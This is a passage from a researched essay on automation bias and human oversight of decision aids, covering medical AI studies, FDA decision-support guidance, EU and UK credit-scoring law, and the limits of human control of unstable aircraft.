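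The effect is probably smaller in a real clinic. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, points out that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The experiment also had no unaided readings, so the gap between the two columns combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

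*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) does have an unaided baseline. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI wrongly marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers saw nothing remarkable on those scans in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. Long experience protected readers fully here but only partly in the mammography study, though with 30 readings per group the difference may be chance.

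Clinicians may find an AI's missed finding harder to resist than a false alarm, because the screen shows nothing to disagree with. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. The researchers had filled the test with AI errors, so this result too is evidence of a weakness but a poor estimate of everyday harm.

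Experiments with planted errors cannot show whether a tool helps overall. The best evidence comes from a Swedish screening trial with 105,934 women, also in Sánchez's review. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and had 44 per cent less reading to do. Relying on a good tool can improve results on average even if its users catch few of its mistakes.

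Doctors may not defer to machines more than to human experts. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, researchers attributed the same wrong advice to either an AI system or a human expert, and physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Logg and colleagues used amateurs as their human advisers, so they left the comparison with experts untested. The preference for the machine may disappear when the human alternative is an expert, and some of what researchers call automation bias may be a general readiness to take advice when unsure.

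A decision aid can also change a doctor's confidence in an assessment without changing the assessment itself. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked radiology trainees why they had revised their assessments after seeing AI output. Those who changed a grade said about equally often that they had overlooked a finding and that they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. Agreement from an AI may therefore reassure a doctor who has not looked at the image again.

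### Training, warnings and explanations

Language models differ from other decision aids because they can propose a whole diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, tested 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half the physicians, chosen at random, the recommendations were unaltered. For the other half, they contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70 per cent of the physicians chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

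Graders scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9 per cent and the group whose advice contained errors averaged 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice, so the effect on the other three was probably larger.

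The course did not fully protect the physicians. But as Sánchez notes, everyone in the trial had taken it, so the result cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

One safeguard Dratsch suggested was showing users how confident the system is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested a version of this with 72 physicians with AI training and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again covered six cases and contained serious errors in three. A control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw how accurate the model was on standard tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. Three language models from different families supplied the rating.

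The warnings raised scores by 7.6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be slight or nearly twice the estimate. The physicians got both kinds of information together, so it is impossible to tell whether the general figure or the traffic light caused the improvement. The traffic light is also a decision aid itself. It can warn of an error only if the other models do not make the same one, so a physician who learns to trust a green light may miss errors that the models share.

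A doctor who can follow a model's reasoning can look for flaws in it, but the evidence that explanations help is mixed. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), physicians diagnosed radiology cases more accurately when the model set out its reasoning step by step than when it gave only an answer. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to check. That could explain the different findings, because some explanations make an answer easier to check, while others only make it more persuasive.

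Physicians also fail to use good advice. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76 per cent for those with access to GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those without it, while the model alone scored 92 per cent. Sánchez suggests that doctors cannot easily tell when to defer to the model because checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, whereas a marked spot on an image is quick to inspect. The trial did not test that explanation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) mentions a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance.

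Learning how cases turned out may not correct misplaced trust. DHInsights reports an experiment in which doctors failed to notice that a treatment was useless, although they saw evidence that their patients had not healed. They were also no better than lay people at spotting the AI's classification errors. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, forecasters quickly lost faith in a model, but they saw the true figure beside each forecast. Doctors usually wait much longer to learn the outcome, and have to work out whether the patient would have recovered anyway.

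### Doctors who go back to working without the aid

Doctors need skill to notice when a tool is wrong and overrule it. The most direct evidence on whether using a tool erodes that skill comes from colonoscopy. Endoscopists look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and the main measure of their quality is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Software that marks suspicious spots on the live video can raise that share. In one randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, it rose from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent.

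Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors performed without the software once it was in routine use. Using records from four Polish centres, they compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. According to Sánchez, the 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent). The fall of 6 percentage points was statistically significant and persisted after adjustment for other factors.

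The study was not randomised, so something else may have changed between the two periods. Sánchez mentions trends over time, the season and the mix of patients. The mix of patients seems the most serious, because once a clinic has the software, the examinations that doctors still do without it may be unusual ones. Even if the AI did cause the doctors to find less, three months of records cannot show whether they lost a skill or temporarily stopped looking as hard.

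A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases and measured the share in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
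| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI, but there is no sign that they learned anything lasting from it. Afterwards, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. The inexperienced group's detection rate did rise from 31.9 per cent at the start to 36.3 per cent in the last phase, but this gain disappeared once the analysis took account of which doctor did each examination. The three doctors with the lowest detection rates at the start did only 56 of the group's 476 examinations in the last phase, which raised the average.

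This trial is stronger in that the comparison was planned in advance and the same doctors were followed through every phase. But everyone went through the phases in the same order, so changes over time are a problem here too, and there is little data on how those three doctors did after the AI. The experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI, which may mean they never came to depend on it. The choice of measure also matters, because a doctor who had stopped noticing the smallest growths could still score well in Norway, whereas much of the software's benefit in the 685-patient trial lay in adenomas of 5 millimetres or less.

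The two results are also closer than their conclusions suggest. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma after exposure to AI were 0.69 times the earlier odds (95 per cent interval 0.53 to 0.89), after adjustment for other factors. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds ratio for finding polyps was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), adjusted only for which doctor did the examination. The Norwegian figures make a fall as large as the Polish estimate unlikely, but both results are compatible with a 15 or 20 per cent fall in the odds.

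A better test would need people who never had the aid. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define what they call the skilling effect as an average over all the decision-makers in a trial:

skilling effect = (result without the aid now, after having it for every earlier case) − (result without the aid now, having never had it)

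A negative value means a loss of skill if a higher result is better. Nobody can observe both terms for the same doctor at the same time, and the Polish and Norwegian studies used the doctor's own earlier results in place of the second. Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising when each person starts and stops using the aid, with some having it throughout and others never, so that changes in season or patients would affect all the groups alike. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that they reviewed dealt with how behaviour changes over repeated use.

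A tool that only advises could wear down the skill needed to overrule it, but the evidence does not yet establish that it does. A more immediate problem is that doctors can keep this skill and still not use it. In the eye-tracking study, readers had the same skill with and without the AI, but with it running they found far fewer of the cancers it missed.

### What patients want from automation

Studies of patients have examined their attitudes more than their behaviour. In *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support*, You and Zhou (2026) studied how much a machine should do on its own at home, whereas the experiment on imagined operations compared doctors with computers. Their system recognises a pill and records that the user has taken it. One version asked the user to confirm before it recorded anything, another recorded automatically but offered an undo button,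 and a third did everything itself and offered no routine way to undo a record.

The 53 participants found the fully automatic version less disruptive but rated it lower for trust, autonomy, transparency, dignity and satisfaction. They preferred automation that saved effort and let them correct it. All three versions used the same recognition software, so a difference in accuracy cannot explain the ratings. In interviews with 11 older adults, preferences varied with how worried they were about privacy, how confident they were with technology and how vulnerable they felt.

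The physicians in the trials had the freedom that these participants wanted, but often did not use it. This does not show that doctors trust software more than patients do, because the trials measured behaviour while the home study measured opinions, and a wrong diagnosis is not comparable to a wrong entry in a pill log. But patients who find an AI acceptable because a doctor makes the final decision may overestimate how independent that decision is.

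### Which aids count as medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, including some software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the guidance in force since 29 January 2026, explains how the agency interprets those criteria. The guidance is not binding, but developers who depart from it must still satisfy the law. The table applies the criteria to an image classifier that labels a photograph of a skin lesion malignant or benign without giving reasons, and to an alert that two prescribed drugs interact.

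| To be exempt, the software must | Opaque image classifier | Drug-interaction alert |
|---|---|---|
| Not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors | Fails | Passes |
| Work with medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines | Fails | Passes |
| Support a health professional with recommendations, without replacing or directing their judgement | Fails, because it gives a specific diagnosis | Passes |
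| Let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation | Fails, because it gives no reasons | Passes if it shows the drugs and the source of the warning |

The last criterion separates advice from something closer to a decision. It is meant to keep professionals from relying primarily on the software when they diagnose or treat a patient. According to the full text transcribed in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) by Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, the FDA recommends that developers state who the software is for and what data it needs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. It also recommends that the output show the relevant facts about the patient, including any missing data.

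In the FDA's view, software for urgent decisions also fails this criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning. The agency cites automation bias as a concern. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the 2022 version of the guidance had drawn criticism. According to the National Law Review, urgency under the revised guidance matters mostly for whether the professional can review the recommendation, whereas previously it also disqualified software under the criterion about recommendations.

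The image classifier would be a device even if its reasoning were fully visible, because it analyses an image. Opacity determines whether software is a device only when the software works from other data. One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the patient's record and the radiologist's written findings. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases, and its users have plenty of time. It is still a device, solely because the doctor cannot see which information it used, whether the training cases resemble the patient, or which factors led to the recommendation.

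The interaction alert passes because a doctor can look up the warning in the drug's approved labelling. A small change in the task can reverse the outcome, as two FDA examples about the heart drug digoxin show. Software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin can be exempt, but software that judges whether a patient has digoxin poisoning and indicates the antidote is a device because it gives a specific, urgent directive.

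Doctors may still use an alert poorly even if it passes the test. If they see too many warnings, they may start to dismiss them all, a problem known as alert fatigue. The review criterion addresses only the opposite mistake of relying too much on the software. It also concerns what the software is meant to let doctors do, not what they do in practice. Dratsch's radiologists could see the mammogram and still went along with wrong grades. The criterion makes most sense where checking is quick, as it is with a drug label.

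Doctors cannot detect some of a decision aid's failures by reviewing its recommendations, however carefully. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false alarms. Reviewing every alert would have revealed many of the false alarms but not the missed cases, because those produced no alert. The 2026 guidance classifies sepsis alarms as devices.

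## When a credit score counts as a decision in European law

Since December 2023, a credit score can itself count as a decision under European data protection law, even though the agency that produces it never refuses anyone a loan. The agency estimates how likely someone is to repay, and a bank uses the score as an aid in deciding whether to lend.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human step in.

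### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA, a private German company, supplies banks and other businesses with information about people's creditworthiness. It places each person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes the person will behave as others in the group have. The resulting score is the probability that the person will, for example, repay a loan.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

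OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint. OQ then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score was already an automated decision. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the CJEU's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

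In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU considered the three conditions of Article 22 in turn. The first is that there is a decision, and the court read that word broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. The second is that the decision rests solely on automated processing, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. The third is that the decision significantly affects the person. Here the court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' finding that a bank refuses a consumer with an insufficient score "in almost all cases".

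The bank's employees matter only to the last of these conditions. Because the court treated the score as the decision, it had to ask only whether a machine produced the score and whether the score largely settled the outcome. Article 22 therefore still covers the score when a loan officer nearly always follows it. If the bank's refusal were the only decision, the question would instead be whether a person at the bank had really taken part in it.

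The court chose this reading mainly because the alternative would leave a gap in legal protection. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not have made a decision and so would not have to explain the score. The bank would have made the decision, but it could not explain the score because it generally does not know how the agency calculated it. OQ would then have a right to an explanation but could not get it from either company.

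SCHUFA had some grounds for its position, since a bank is free to ignore a score and an agency may never learn what the bank did with it. But if that freedom were enough to exempt the score from Article 22, companies could avoid the article by having one firm calculate scores and another refuse credit. This concern about avoidance is weaker when a bank calculates its own scores, because the bank then has both the information and the power to refuse. The court's broad reading of "decision" might cover such scores too, but the court did not have to settle that in this case.

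Under the ruling, if a lender draws strongly on a credit score, the score is unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court thought only one national law might authorise SCHUFA's scoring, a section of the German data protection act. It doubted that this section was enough, because the section regulates how businesses use scores and not how agencies produce them. The CJEU left that question to the German judges.

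### The same score at two lenders

The ruling covers scores on which a lender "draws strongly". Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, read it to mean that an agency makes automated decisions when lenders rely heavily on its scores. The legal line therefore depends on how much a bank relies on the score, not on what its staff think of the software. The same score could be a decision aid at one bank and a decision at another, so the agency's legal duties would depend on how its customers use the score. The FDA's test for medical software, by contrast, depends mostly on what the software is designed to let doctors do.

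Suppose two lenders buy the same score, and each receives 200 applications that fall below the agency's recommended cut-off. Lender A approves 60 of them anyway, overturning the score in 30 per cent of cases. Lender B approves 2, or 1 per cent. Lender B closely resembles the bank in the SCHUFA case, because it almost always refuses applicants with low scores. Lender A is harder to classify, because it still refuses 70 per cent of these applications and the court did not set a percentage at which a lender counts as drawing strongly on a score.

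The rates are weaker evidence of how good the decisions are. Suppose a careful reviewer with all the evidence would approve 20 of the 200 low-scoring applicants at each lender.

| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring applicants approved | 60 | 2 |
| Applicants who should have been approved | 20 | 20 |
| Good applicants refused, at best | 0 | 18 |
| Bad applicants approved, at best | 40 | 0 |

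Lender B refuses at least 18 people who deserved a loan, which suggests its staff are not reviewing the files properly. But Lender A approves at least 40 people who did not deserve one, so its high approval rate does not show good judgment. If a careful review would have approved only 2 applicants, Lender B might have made no mistakes.

A high rate of disagreement with the score doesn't prove that a person was involved either. Lender A might run a second program that approves every low-scoring applicant who owns a home. It also matters which decisions the rate includes. A lender could disagree with the score in 30 per cent of all cases by refusing many people with good scores, and still refuse everyone with a bad one. Its overall rate would suggest that it decides independently of the score, but a low score would always determine the outcome.

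A better test is to have loan officers decide a sample of cases before they see the score. Suppose Lender B's officers would refuse 150 of the 200 applicants on their own but refuse 198 once they know the scores. The score then accounts for at least 48 refusals. If they would have refused 197 on their own, the score makes little difference. An outsider who saw only the final decisions could not tell these two situations apart. The Wiesbaden court's finding was about how often low scores led to refusals and did not include this comparison.

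### What the agency has to explain

The CJEU returned to credit scoring in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her little about how it had reached this result, except that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

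An Austrian court had already found in 2019 that this was not enough, but CK could not get the decision enforced. A Vienna court then appointed an expert to work out what information the company had to give her. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that CK could check hers against them.

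The CJEU ruled that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company "actually applied" to their data. Providing a complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, an agency might tell an applicant that the score would have passed the threshold if they had lived at their address for three years instead of one.

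An explanation like this is easier to use than a formula, but harder to check. An applicant can see that the agency has the wrong address history, but cannot tell whether the address affected the score as much as the agency claims. The court's ruling on trade secrets addresses part of this problem. A company that wants to keep information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The court therefore found that an Austrian rule was incompatible with the GDPR because it generally denied access whenever access would compromise a trade secret.

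The explanations that researchers tested on doctors were meant to help the software's user, whereas the explanation in CK's case is mainly meant to let the person affected by the decision contest it. That explanation can therefore be useful even if it does not change how closely a loan officer follows the score.

### Which rules apply in late 2026

Article 22 is still in force in its original form, but the EU may change it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. One amendment concerns the exception for decisions necessary for a contract. A strict reading of "necessary" makes the exception hard for a bank to use if a loan officer could have made the same decision. Under the amendment, a human's ability to make the decision would no longer prevent the bank from fully automating it.

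The Council of the EU, which represents the governments of the member states, has gone back and forth on this. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed an early Council text in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) because the text appeared to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. But a June Council draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), again stated that a company may automate a decision that a human could take. It also described Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions, as the existing law does.

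Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, objects that under the amendment a company could justify automation simply by building a business that depends on it. A lender that promised loans in 30 seconds could argue that no human was fast enough. But many customers may want loans that quickly, and they would still have the right to human intervention afterwards. The amendment would make it easier to justify an automated decision, but would not reverse the SCHUFA ruling on what counts as one.

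The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations on the final text can start only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position.

A different EU law makes the line less important for borrowers. Under the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026, consumers can ask for human intervention whenever a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing. They can ask for an explanation, give their point of view and request a review. These rights apply even if the assessment is only partly automated, so applicants at both Lender A and Lender B would have them.

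The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The SCHUFA ruling came after Brexit, so it does not bind British courts, but they may take it into account.

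The British test focuses on what the human does. A loan officer at Lender B who reads each file, has the authority to disagree and usually concludes that the score is right could be meaningfully involved despite the 1 per cent rate, while an officer who only clicks "confirm" 200 times is not. This matters less than in the EU because British lenders no longer need one of the three exceptions to automate a significant decision, unless it relies on especially sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must still tell applicants about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it.

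The EU's AI Act regulates the design of the software. It classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, which Article 14 names.

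Article 14 was due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules by up to 16 months (Society for Computers & Law, *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*, 2026). The Council gave the revised rules final approval on 29 June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and Article 14 will now apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027.

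Naming automation bias in a law may do little to reduce it. Even the AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial did worse when the advice was wrong. The power to reverse a score is also of little use to an officer who has two minutes for each file and no information besides the score.

### Whether a human reviewer improves the result

All these rules are based on the assumption that people benefit when a human can step in. The experimental evidence is less encouraging, at least on accuracy. In *Putting a human in the loop* (*PLoS ONE*, 2024), Sele and Chugunova had 292 people choose between recommendations from an algorithm and from another participant for a prediction task. Only some of them could adjust the recommendation they chose.

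Participants chose the algorithm over an equally accurate human 66 per cent of the time, and being able to adjust its recommendations raised this preference by 7 percentage points. But their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate, partly because they were least likely to intervene when the recommendations were worst.

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) included a lending task in which online workers predicted whether borrowers would repay, with help from a statistical risk assessment. No matter how the researchers presented the assessment, the workers could not judge how accurate its predictions or their own were, and they did not rely on it more when it performed better. They also used it in biased ways. These workers were not trained loan officers, but a bank that wants its staff to catch wrong scores is asking them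 to judge the accuracy of predictions, which the workers could not do.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that humans and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better when the humans on their own were more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate. Human review is therefore most likely to help when the reviewer has information the software lacks.

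Credit decisions are often reviewed because the applicant has information that the score missed. OQ, for example, believed that some of SCHUFA's data about her was wrong. A reviewer who hears from the applicant can learn about a mistaken entry or a new job, whereas participants in forecasting experiments usually work from much the same facts as the algorithm. These experiments are therefore better evidence against having staff second-guess every score than against reviewing cases in which an applicant has produced new information. A review can also be valuable for reasons other than accuracy, because someone answers the applicant's objections.

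### Loan officer or algorithm

Few studies have asked borrowers whether they would prefer a human or an algorithm to make the decision. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, by the law professors Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch, describes an online survey of about 4,000 people. Each person considered one of four decisions: a bank loan, a coffee-shop gift card, a place in a clinical trial or a traffic fine. Each was randomly assigned a human or an algorithm, received information about both, and could switch.

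In the loan scenario, 58.4 per cent chose the algorithm, not significantly different from the 56.4 per cent who chose it for the gift card, although a loan matters much more. For the traffic fine, 56 per cent chose the human. The stakes may explain part of the difference, but a fine is also a punishment, and someone accused of an offence may hope a human will be lenient.

The 58.4 per cent partly reflects the terms on offer, not just a preference for algorithms. Across the four scenarios, 61 per cent chose the algorithm when it was cheaper or offered a greater benefit, compared with 43 per cent when neither option had this advantage. When one option made many errors and the other made few, 74 per cent chose the more accurate one. Access to private information made no significant difference. People also tended to keep the decision-maker they started with, and 62 per cent of those assigned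 an algorithm stayed with it.

When people in the survey had no information about the accuracy of either option, 65 per cent chose the human. Loan applicants rarely know how often a bank's software or its staff make mistakes, so the survey may overstate how many of them would choose the algorithm. Some may also believe that a loan officer would notice something about them that the software would miss. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists this belief among the general reasons people avoid algorithms.

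People's reactions may change once they know the outcome. Yalcin, Lim, Puntoni and colleagues (*Thumbs Up or Down*, 2022) found that people accepted by a company responded less warmly to it if an algorithm, rather than a person, had made the decision. Who decided made less difference when the company rejected them. The finding concerns how people felt about the company, so it does not show which decision-maker they would have chosen beforehand.

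The survey also offered a clearer choice than many banks do. At Lender B, an applicant with a low score who asked for a loan officer would still get the answer the score implies 99 times out of 100. The applicant may prefer the officer because they expect independent judgment, without knowing how rarely it changes the result.

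## Aircraft that no pilot can fly without a computer

People often claim that many modern vehicles exceed a human's ability to control them. They may mean that a vehicle strays from its path faster than a person can correct it, or that it has more controls than one person can coordinate by hand. They may also mean that danger arrives faster than a person can react, as when a child runs in front of a car.

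The claim about straying vehicles is the strongest, because someone who cannot correct a vehicle as fast as it strays cannot drive it at all, whereas someone who is too slow to brake for the child can still drive the car the rest of the time. It is also the easiest claim to test, because engineers have measured how fast some aircraft stray and how fast people can correct them.

### Why designers build unstable aircraft

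An aircraft is statically stable if it tends to return to its previous orientation after a disturbance. When a gust lifts the nose, the wings meet the air at a steeper angle and produce more lift. If the extra lift acts behind the aircraft's centre of gravity, it pushes the nose back down. If it acts ahead of the centre of gravity, it pushes the nose up further, which produces still more lift.

In the lecture *Respect the Unstable*, Stein (1989) argued to control engineers that society was trusting them with more and more unstable systems. The printed version (Stein, 2003) explains why designers want unstable aircraft. A stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes down to balance the wings, so the wings have to hold up the aircraft and also counter the push from the tail. This burns more fuel, and the tail adds weight. A less stable aircraft can be lighter and burn less fuel, and it responds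 faster to the pilot.

People can fly a mildly unstable aircraft by hand, as the Wright brothers did. The X-29, an experimental American jet with forward-swept wings that flew from 1984 to 1992, was much harder to control. Its designers wanted it to be slightly unstable at supersonic speeds. But the point where lift acts moves far forward when an aircraft slows below the speed of sound, which made the X-29 severely unstable at subsonic speeds.

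Engineers express an aircraft's stability as its static margin, the distance between the centre of gravity and the point where changes in lift act, as a percentage of the wing's average depth from front to back. A negative margin means the aircraft is unstable. *Dynamics and Controls Flight Testing of the X-29A Airplane* (Gera, 1986) gives margins of −5 and −8 per cent for two earlier unstable test aircraft and nearly −40 per cent for the X-29. On its *X-29* page, DARPA, the US defence research agency that helped to develop the X-29, calls it the most aerodynamically unstable aircraft ever built. In the foreword to Johnsen's *Sweeping Forward* (2013), the test pilot Rogers Smith recalls reading letters from technical experts who warned the team not to fly the X-29.

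NASA's *X-29 Advanced Technology Demonstrator Aircraft* (2021) reports that the design avoided the drag of a conventional tail, but that the aircraft did not show the overall reduction in drag that earlier studies had predicted.

### What fly-by-wire does

In older aircraft, cables and rods connect the pilot's stick to the steering surfaces. Fly-by-wire replaces the cables and rods with electrical signals that pass through a computer. The pilot of an X-29 used the stick to request a rate of rotation or, in faster flight, an acceleration. The computer compared this request with readings from motion sensors and moved the surfaces to make the aircraft's motion match it.

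Because the computer reads the sensors continuously, it can also correct disturbances that the pilot has not noticed. On the X-29, it sent up to 40 commands a second. It controlled the pitch of the nose with three sets of surfaces: small wings near the front, flaps on the main wings and flaps beside the tail. A pilot doing the same job would have had to coordinate all three, but even with a single perfect lever for pitch, the pilot would still have had to keep up with the instability.

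### How much delay a person can afford

Let x be the distance between the nose's actual angle and the angle the pilot wants. If nobody corrects it, a small deviation x₀ grows exponentially:

x(t) = x₀e^(λt)

Here λ is the growth rate, and the deviation doubles every ln 2 ÷ λ seconds, where ln 2 is about 0.69. At λ = 6 per second, it doubles in about 0.12 seconds.

Now suppose that the pilot pushes back in proportion to the deviation, but with a delay of τ seconds. Each correction then answers the deviation as it was τ seconds earlier:

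dx/dt = λx(t) − kx(t − τ)

The strength of the correction, k, must be greater than λ, or the deviation will keep growing. But if k is too large, the pilot pushes hard against a deviation that has already changed, and the nose swings back and forth, farther each time.

To see when any value of k will work, treat the deviation as changing steadily over the delay, so that its old value is about x − τ(dx/dt). Substituting this gives

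(1 − kτ)(dx/dt) = (λ − k)x

When k is greater than λ, the right-hand side pushes x back towards zero only if 1 − kτ is positive, so k must be less than 1/τ. So k must lie between λ and 1/τ, which is possible only if λτ is less than 1. The exact equation allows slightly stronger corrections than this approximation does, but it also requires λτ to be less than 1.

At λ = 6 per second, a delay of 0.15 seconds gives λτ = 0.9, so correction is possible, but a delay of 0.2 seconds gives λτ = 1.2, so no strength of correction works.

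The pilot with the shorter delay is not much better off. Solving the exact equation shows that k has to be between 6 and about 7 per second. A pilot who aims for the middle of that range but pushes 10 per cent too hard or too softly will lose the aircraft. The deviation also grows to about two and a half times its original size before the first correction takes effect.

Real flying needs much more margin. Gusts keep arriving, the aircraft's response changes with its speed and fuel load, and the pilot has other things to do. The control surfaces also take time to move, and there is more lag because moving them speeds up or slows down the rotation rather than directly changing the angle. However, a pilot who also reacts to how fast the nose is moving can tolerate a longer delay than the formula suggests. The formula therefore only roughly indicates where control of a real aircraft becomes very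 difficult.

### The measured human limit

In *A "Critical" Tracking Task for Manual Control Research*, Jex, McDonnell and Phatak (1966) had each participant stabilise a simple system with this kind of instability, whose growth rate kept rising until the participant lost control. The growth rate at that point depended mainly on the participant's effective time delay, as the formula would suggest.

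Allen, Hogue and Parseghian reviewed this and other research on pilots and drivers in *Control of Unstable Systems*. They give the limits as time constants (1/λ), and the other two columns follow from these.

| Operator | Shortest manageable time constant | Growth rate λ | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 0.5 s | 2 per second | 0.35 s |
| Well practised | 0.3 s | 3.3 per second | 0.21 s |
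| Well practised, at the limit, with a steering wheel | 0.2 s | 5 per second | 0.14 s |
| Well practised, at the limit, with a stiff aircraft stick | 0.15 s | 6.7 per second | 0.10 s |

Jex and colleagues used a stick that responds to force and barely moves, so the limit in the last row is the one that applies to their task. That limit is for a trained person with an ideal control and nothing else to attend to.

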